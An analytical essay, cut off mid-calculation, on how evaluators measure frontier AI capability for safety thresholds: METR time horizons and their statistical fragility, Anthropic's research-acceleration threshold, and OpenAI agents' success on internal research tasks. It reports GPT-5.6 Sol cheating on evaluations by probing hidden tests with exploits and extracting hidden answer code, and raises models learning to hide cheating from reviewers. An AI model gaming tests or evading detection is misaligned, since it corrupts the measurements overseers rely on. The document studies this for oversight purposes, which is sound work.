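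## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol: models beyond the range of the test

AISI ran short of hard cyber tasks in April 2026. METR had the same problem with software tasks in February, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. METR's published estimate of the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

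When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, partly because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When models saturate a time-horizon test, their estimated horizons keep changing, but the estimates depend on a handful of tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or 20 hours.

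### Why the upper limit is unstable

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite take a person 16 hours or longer. The logistic curve gives a sense of how little five tasks can settle. Opus 4.6's horizons at 50% and 80% success imply a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of $h$ hours solves a 16-hour task with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (16/h)^{0.6}}$$

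| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving a 16-hour task | Expected successes on five such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 43% | 2.1 |
| 20 hours | 53% | 2.7 |
| 40 hours | 63% | 3.2 |
| 80 hours | 72% | 3.6 |

Doubling a model's time horizon adds about half a success on average, while chance alone typically shifts the count by one. Five tasks are therefore too few to distinguish a 20-hour model from a 40-hour or even an 80-hour one.

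Shorter tasks give only indirect evidence about time horizons this long. On the same curve, a model with a 20-hour time horizon solves 86% of one-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon solves 93%. METR's fit uses that difference, but extrapolating from one-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The upper end of the interval is even more fragile. METR calculates it with a bootstrap, which resamples the suite's roughly 80 task families with replacement. Suppose all the long tasks that a model fails belong to three families. The chance that a sample misses all three is $(77/80)^{80}$, or about 5%. Without those failures, little keeps the fitted horizon from reaching hundreds of hours. Only 2.5% of samples lie above the upper end of the interval, so the samples that miss all three families determine it.

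The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded lengths are too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. The effect may be modest, though. When METR capped every length at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

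### The March 2026 correction

METR's method is supposed to choose the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that make an agent's results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, its code also penalised steep slopes. It maximised

$$10 \cdot \ell(h, \beta) - \beta^2$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. The second term should not have been there. It made every curve a little too flat, and for a strong model, which solves most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the 50% point moved the other way.

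Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons estimated for recent models by up to 20%. Becker recalled a figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, presumably from before the correction. The corrected figure is 12 hours, which is 17% lower.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so with a 4-month doubling time it delays reaching a threshold by five or six weeks. That delay is small compared with the interval around Opus 4.6's horizon. METR also tried about ten other reasonable ways to fit the success rates, and these changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The method that best predicted results on held-out tasks used one slope for all models, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

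The choice of tasks made at least as much difference. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to about seven hours. Almost all of the drop came from excluding four machine-learning problems, which Opus 4.6 solved in 86% to 100% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 0% to 50%. Whether Opus 4.6 had passed a 10-hour threshold therefore depended on whether METR counted those four problems.

### Mythos Preview and the burden of proof

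On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the length beyond which METR no longer trusts its test suite. It is not a guaranteed minimum, since the interval starts well below it.

When an interval is this wide, the outcome depends on what the rule requires to be proved. A developer that could continue only by showing that its agent was below 20 hours would have had to stop with Opus 4.6 in February, because that interval reached 66 hours. If the developer had to stop only when the agent was proved to be above 20 hours, it could have continued even with Mythos. The Mythos interval would not have been enough to prove that the agent was above 10 hours either.

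A threshold in hours also needs to specify the kind of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark built with Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the source code. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, but they were much weaker on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. They would already have crossed a 40-hour threshold on software that is easy to check, and nobody could have given a comparable figure for those other challenges.

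### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol raised a different problem, because its horizon depended mainly on how METR scored reward hacking. METR usually uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for suspicious behaviour. Several people then review the flagged runs, and METR counts confirmed cheating as failure.

In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

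The table gives METR's estimates under three scoring rules. The last two columns show when a trend that starts at the central estimate and doubles every 4 months would reach a 20-hour or 40-hour threshold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 20-hour threshold | 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 months away | 7 months away |
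| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | passed 7 months earlier | passed 3 months earlier |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | passed at least 15 months earlier | passed at least 11 months earlier |

The bottom row is hard to take literally. Fifteen months before June 2026, the best public models had horizons of about an hour.

A simple model shows what each rule assumes. Suppose that at some task length an agent succeeds honestly in a share $s$ of its runs and cheats in a share $c$. If it could have solved a fraction $u$ of the cheating runs honestly, its true success rate is

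$$s + c\,u$$

Counting cheating as failure assumes that none of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly ($u = 0$), and counting it as success assumes that all of them would have ($u = 1$). Leaving those runs out gives a success rate of $s/(1-c)$, where $s$ is the share of all runs that succeed honestly and $c$ is the share that involve cheating. This assumes that the agent would have done as well in the cheating runs as it did in the others. If 30% of runs on 16-hour tasks succeed honestly and 40% involve cheating, the success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The agent's 50% horizon would then be below, at or above 16 hours, respectively.

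Agents probably cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve. METR found across the industry that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. If Sol behaved the same way, excluding its cheating runs mostly removes runs that would otherwise have failed, and the 71-hour estimate is too high. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of what Sol can do without cheating. It is probably too low, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly.

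With a 20-hour threshold, the safety margin would have required a developer that tests every six months to act under all three rules, because at a 4-month doubling time, 11.3 hours becomes 32 hours before the next test. With a 40-hour threshold, the developer could have continued if cheating counted as failure, but only by relying on the central estimate and ignoring an interval that already reached 40 hours.

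The gap between the scoring rules' results had been growing. Counting reward hacking as success lengthened the horizon by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours, or 13 hours if reward hacking counts as success, a factor of 2.3. For Sol, the factor was at least 24. METR cautions that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat, so these figures don't isolate a trend in the models themselves.

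METR's usual rule also depends on reviewers catching the cheating. Any cheating they miss counts as success, so an agent that learned to hide its cheating better would get a longer horizon without getting better at honest work. A developer that used the horizon to decide how much work the agent may do alone would then give it more freedom even though it had become harder to supervise.

### How METR judged Sol without a reliable horizon

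METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

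Relying on the trend is a problem if the test is meant to show whether a model has broken it. The trend also gives very different estimates depending on the starting model. Extending GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours from March with a 4-month doubling time gives about 11 hours by late June, which agrees with the lowest estimate for Sol. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives 27 hours, above the 20-hour bound that METR had used for OpenAI the previous November.

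The comparison with existing models is a better argument. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, with cheating counted as failure, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. If those models had not automated AI research, a similar model probably wouldn't either, whatever its exact horizon. But the argument works only for a model that trails or matches others already in use, and here it relied partly on scores supplied by the company being evaluated.

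METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had detected and reported incidents that included concealment. It warned that if future models visibly misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. That limits what a developer could infer from a falling rate of cheating.

By September, METR was assessing a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, without relying on a time horizon. METR (2026) used five tasks and had access to the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days. In one task, the model competed under constraints to speed up the training of a small language model. Another tested its judgment of conceptual arguments. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. These questions address the danger more directly than a time horizon does, but five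 tasks don't produce a trend that anyone can extrapolate.

### The November 2026 suite

As of early September, METR had added no model to its public chart since Mythos in May. The gap ended on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on the new suite, TH2. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown more than threefold during that gap.

Timing people on the new suite's longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Three successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000, not counting payments for failed attempts.

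According to Newsroom America, METR estimated the times. This is cheaper than measuring them but less accurate. If the errors METR found in March also apply to longer tasks, 80% of the tasks it estimates at 40 hours actually take between 10 and 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces that noise, but it does not correct a shared tendency among the estimators to guess too high or too low.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This falls between the doubling times METR had reported in January, which were 89 days for the fit starting in 2024 and 131 days for the fit starting in 2023. On these figures, growth had not slowed to the old 7-month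 pace or clearly sped up again.

A fairly large error in the new task lengths can leave the slope almost unchanged if the trend covers enough time. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives ten doublings in three years. If the new suite overstates the latest models' horizons by a factor of two, one of those doublings is spurious, and the true doubling time is 4 months. Over a single year, the same error would make the true doubling time 5.1 months. The re-analysis by ErnestScribbler also found the doubling time robust, and found that uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

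The level is harder to confirm. Going from 16 hours for Mythos in April to 40 hours for Astra in September implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. This close agreement is weak evidence because the Mythos interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Starting from 8.5 hours would imply a doubling time of just over two months, and starting from 55 would mean that the horizon had shrunk.

Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. This is close to METR's figure of a working week and gives it some support. But it is not a separate measurement, because converting an index score into hours requires extending a relationship found among models METR had already measured.

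TH2 therefore gives developers a growth trend they can plan with and a rough estimate of a model's time horizon on tidy, checkable work. The estimate is informative for a 20-hour threshold on that kind of work, because Astra would be below the threshold only if METR had overstated its horizon by a factor of two. With a 40-hour threshold, an error of a few per cent in either direction could change whether Astra is above it. A developer could still use the 3.6-month doubling time to schedule its next test, but would need other evidence to decide whether its current agent had already passed the threshold.

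METR has neither a slope nor a level in hours for work that depends on judgment. Models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. There has been some progress on designing evaluations, where Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts may differ only in how they treat a borderline result, but a developer could hardly base a limit on such a fine distinction.

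Moving up a few verbal grades in a year doesn't give a doubling time either, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

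## Anthropic's threshold on the rate of AI progress

A 40-hour threshold is of little use when nobody can tell whether the newest agent has passed it. Anthropic's main threshold for AI-driven research avoids this problem because it depends on the rate of progress instead of the level of capability. The company reaches the threshold when AI makes its models improve about twice as fast as before. On 10 November 2026, two weeks after first filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had done so.

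### From compute multiples to a doubled pace

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that barely passed one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. A 2024 revision added a threshold on the rate of progress. The threshold is two years' worth of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) forecast more directly, by estimating when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far and explaining their assumptions. They also allow a safety margin when deciding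 whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't prescribe a forecasting method or the size of the margin.

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. A single model can meet its threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other route concerns the pace of improvement across models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions:

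- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace.
- The new pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

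Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and the policy distinguishes the two. If progress is measured by time horizon, doubling its pace would halve the doubling time, for example from 7 months to 3.5.

### What Anthropic plans to do at the threshold

The measure most relevant to unattended operation is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", a plan to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, including Anthropic's own AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, and systematic alignment assessments that combine adversarial testing with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It plans to describe its progress on these measures in risk reports and send the reports to outside reviewers.

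Anthropic also set a goal of finding more ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. It reached that goal before it declared the threshold met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the work on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. This work helps against misuse by customers but does little to supervise agents inside the company.

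None of these measures limits how long an agent may run or stops the training of a better one. The policy does recommend stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the version introduced in February a plan of action, since Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The threshold therefore works as an alarm, and the response to it depends largely on what Anthropic decides.

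### A line with a bend in it

Anthropic measures the pace with AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main public evidence is a comparison of how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. A line with one bend describes the idea:

$$A(d) = a + b_1 d + (b_2 - b_1)\max(0,\, d - c), \qquad R = \frac{b_2}{b_1}$$

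Here $A(d)$ is the score of a leading model at date $d$, and $c$ is the date of the bend. The slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the points gained per year before and after $c$. $R$ is the speed-up, and the policy's threshold is $R = 2$.

METR estimated $R$ at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic had made almost two years of progress in one.

As with METR's time horizons, an error shared by every model doesn't change the slopes. But $R$ is meaningful only if every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. If a point near the top takes less progress than one near the bottom, the line will steepen even when the pace of progress is constant.

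### How close Anthropic was in July

Anthropic had paid less attention to the pace of AI progress in its earlier assessments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim about automated research in its February Risk Report. Anthropic had relied on a small, vaguely worded staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

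By the August Risk Report, Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) observes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast.

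Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it didn't reveal that the factor was only 1.5% below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

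METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last date the report covered, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. The threshold can be crossed while the risk is low because it is meant to give early warning.

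| Published | Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | less than 2 |
| November, for July | METR's calculation from the private Risk Report | 1.97 |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

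The September figure is a minimum and the others are based on different data, so these numbers don't show a slowdown after July followed by a recovery. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### Three explanations for the same year

The line visibly steepens in October 2025, but a bend placed after looking at the data always seems more convincing than one predicted beforehand. The date has some independent support, since Claude was just becoming able to write code by itself for hours. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. According to Rodriguez, almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or one benchmark.

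It is harder to say how the progress was spread over the year. Ord, who proposed the half-life model, points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The jump would then be worth about six months of progress at the old pace, based on a simple comparison of the start and end of the year.

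The latest pace could instead be higher than a single straight line shows, because the line gives the average pace since October 2025 and AI's contribution may have grown during the year. The table shows three accounts that each add up to 1.9 years of progress at the old pace. The last assumes that the pace rose steadily from its old level and will keep rising at the same rate.

| What happened after October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | Progress over the following year |
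|---|---|---|
| A six-month jump plus steady growth | 1.4 times | 1.4 years |
| Steady growth at a new pace | 1.9 times | 1.9 years |
| A steadily rising pace | 2.8 times | 3.7 years |

The choice among the three accounts hardly affects a limit on today's agents, because the models are equally capable on all three, but it greatly affects when the next test is due. A developer that wants to test after every six months' worth of progress at the old pace would wait a little over four months in the first case, about three months in the second and, on average, about seven weeks in the third.

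If new models keep arriving at a steady rate, doubling the length of the period covered by the data will cut the error in the new slope by a factor of about 2.8. But that would take another year, during which Anthropic would make nearly two more years' worth of progress at the currently estimated rate.

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. That is a fair defence of METR, but everyone else still can't choose between the rows of the table.

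### Why public models may show no break

The result depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR examined, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that without these models, one can argue that capability jumped with Mythos while the pace otherwise stayed the same, but thinks they rule that out. METR's November time horizons, which cover public models, show no clear further speed-up.

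A growing delay between training and release could reconcile the two pictures. Suppose a company's internal progress doubles in pace and, over the next year, the delay before release grows from two months to five. At the end of the year, the newest public model reflects only the first seven months of faster progress, which equal 14 months at the old pace. The newest public model at the start of the year was two months behind internal progress, so the public line rises by 16 months of old-pace progress in 12 months, an apparent speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

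Anthropic's delays have sometimes been that long. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Public data therefore can't rule out a doubling inside the company or confirm one very well, though the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to try to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced by it.

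Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If it was catching up, its earlier pace was unusually slow, which METR lists as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. The policy uses the fastest extended progress as a baseline, whereas METR used the average pace. If the fastest progress was 20% faster than that average, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

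METR also limits its finding to "well-specified tasks" and is unsure how well it applies to broader work. The error could be in either direction. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not started improving much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### A threshold inside the interval

The policy's threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's interval. Treating the interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the true speed-up was 2 or more. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, which also reflects the redacted evidence, is no more precise.

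A safety margin would have made it clear what to do. Because the upper end of the interval is about 1.5 times the central estimate, a developer that wanted to be reasonably sure its pace had not doubled would have had to act once the measured speed-up reached about 1.4. Anthropic's September figure of "at least 1.5" would have met that threshold. If the company had instead waited until the whole interval was above 2, it would not have acted even in November.

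The lower trigger is the better choice for the safeguards in this policy. Starting to monitor internal agents a few months early takes some money and staff time. If Anthropic starts late, agents may already have done months of research without anyone watching for sabotage. The choice would be less clear if the threshold required the company to stop training.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

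METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, with other causes accounting for the rest. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

The importance of this figure depends on how the policy treats causes. If the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. That would not meet a rule requiring AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic's rule requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even a share of 50% would probably satisfy it.

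The published evidence for the 80% figure is limited. In about 15 interviews with METR, staff described large gains from using AI as an assistant. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

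METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic's redactions extended to the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Its team disagreed about how to interpret the material, although most who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded on the day of publication in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say by how much. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

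That danger is real, and it makes the redactions easier to defend than if they protected only commercial secrets. But it also means the better the evidence for acceleration, the less of it Anthropic can publish. A regulator or second evaluator with access to the full report could check METR's reasoning without making it public.

### Cotra's argument that the acceleration compounds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence and was writing four days before Anthropic reached the same conclusion. Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

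The argument starts from the two sources of progress, more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let $g_c$ and $g_a$ be the old growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. For overall progress to be $R$ times as fast, algorithmic progress has to speed up by

$$x = R + (R-1)\,\frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

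If $R = 2$ and compute grows between half as fast as algorithmic efficiency and equally fast, $x$ is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra gives the same estimate, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of $x$ then takes $x^2$ times as much labour, or between 4 and 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is 10 times as much labour.

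The same steps give very different results for other estimates of the overall speed-up, if AI accounts for all of it.

| Overall speed-up | Required speed-up of algorithmic progress | Required increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ord's figure) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 times |

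Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement shouldn't count for much, since the polls are weak and the model's result depends on an assumed exponent. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI's effect was equivalent to making Anthropic's staff work even four times faster. Still, anyone who accepts that AI has nearly doubled overall progress has to accept that its effect on research labour is considerably larger.

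The more serious claim is that better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. After seeing Anthropic's data, it found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that finding.

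A simple calculation shows what compounding would do to a forecast. Anthropic has just made about two years of old-pace progress in 12 months. Suppose each further block of two years takes a fraction $q$ of the time the previous one took. All the remaining blocks together then take

$$12 \cdot \frac{q}{1-q} \text{ months}$$

If $q$ is one half, the blocks take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and total 12 months. This is consistent with Cotra's remark that the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If $q$ is 0.75, the total is three years, and at 0.9 it is nine. If $q$ is 1, progress continues at the new pace without compounding. Real research can't become infinitely fast, so the calculation must fail at some point, but a forecast with a constant slope would be badly wrong long before then.

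Anthropic's data contain one completed block, which isn't enough to estimate $q$. People who study these risks have still revised their expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, says the report is a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance that it arrives within a year at about one in three. These forecasts rely partly on trust in METR's account of evidence that isn't public.

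Compounding progress is a reason to schedule tests by the amount of progress rather than by the calendar. The 2023 policy did this, so tests came more often when effective compute grew faster. Anthropic's risk reports now come every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubled, six months between reports would cover as much progress as a year did before.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

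In its first filing to investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. This is sensible because the measure lags behind events. If the true pace was 1.9 and rising, even slowly, it was reasonable to expect it to pass 2.

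Outsiders have even less information here than they do about METR's estimate. Anthropic did not name the future models, or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the material it redacted from METR's report. It added only that it was "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised that the company's own analysis of its pace and its position relative to the policy would follow within weeks.

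On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes voluntary steps by Anthropic and proposals for legislation. Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improves security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

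Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing. It also points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. An outside evaluator with access to the company's training records could check both the delay and the classification of research.

The 14-day wait comes closer than anything in the scaling policy to limiting what Anthropic's AI may do. The three unreleased models finished training roughly five or six weeks apart. If each of them advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would cover about a third of the time before the next one finished training. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than that gap, so at that pace no model could help with capabilities research until a newer one had finished training.

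## OpenAI's agents on real research work

Anthropic's threshold and METR's time horizon both rest on test scores. OpenAI has published figures on how often agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them, which are closer to the evidence needed to set a limit on unattended operation. METR's November suite suggested that the best public models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But on OpenAI's research work that October, agents working alone had a roughly even chance of completing a two-hour task.

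### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI samples researchers' ordinary sessions with coding agents rather than using a fixed task suite. In September 2026, OpenAI said it uses an AI classifier to assess whether the agent succeeded, and groups tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

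In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own between March and October.

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected success as much as its length did. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

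These rates are much lower than they would be with a researcher helping. In September, OpenAI said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. In March, agents completed 13% of tasks of this length alone. If over half of that month's successes involved human intervention, the total success rate was at least 26%, and a developer that measured success with people helping would have overestimated how often agents succeed alone by at least a factor of two.

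Better models may not explain the whole rise since March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. OpenAI's September data make this plausible, because agent use had grown notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If a fifth of an agent's tasks are monitoring and the rest are inference code, it succeeds 36% of the time at OpenAI's rates. If monitoring grows to two fifths, the success rate rises to 47% without any improvement in the agent.

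A shift towards harder tasks would instead hide progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If OpenAI's researchers also gave their agents more ambitious tasks, a four-hour task in October may have been harder than one in March.

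### A 50% horizon of about two hours

OpenAI's October figures are enough for a rough time horizon. Taking the geometric midpoint of each band, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of about 2.8 hours and 35% of tasks of about 5.7 hours. On METR's logistic curve, the log odds of success are −0.160 at the shorter length and fall by 0.459 with each doubling. The curve therefore reaches 50% at

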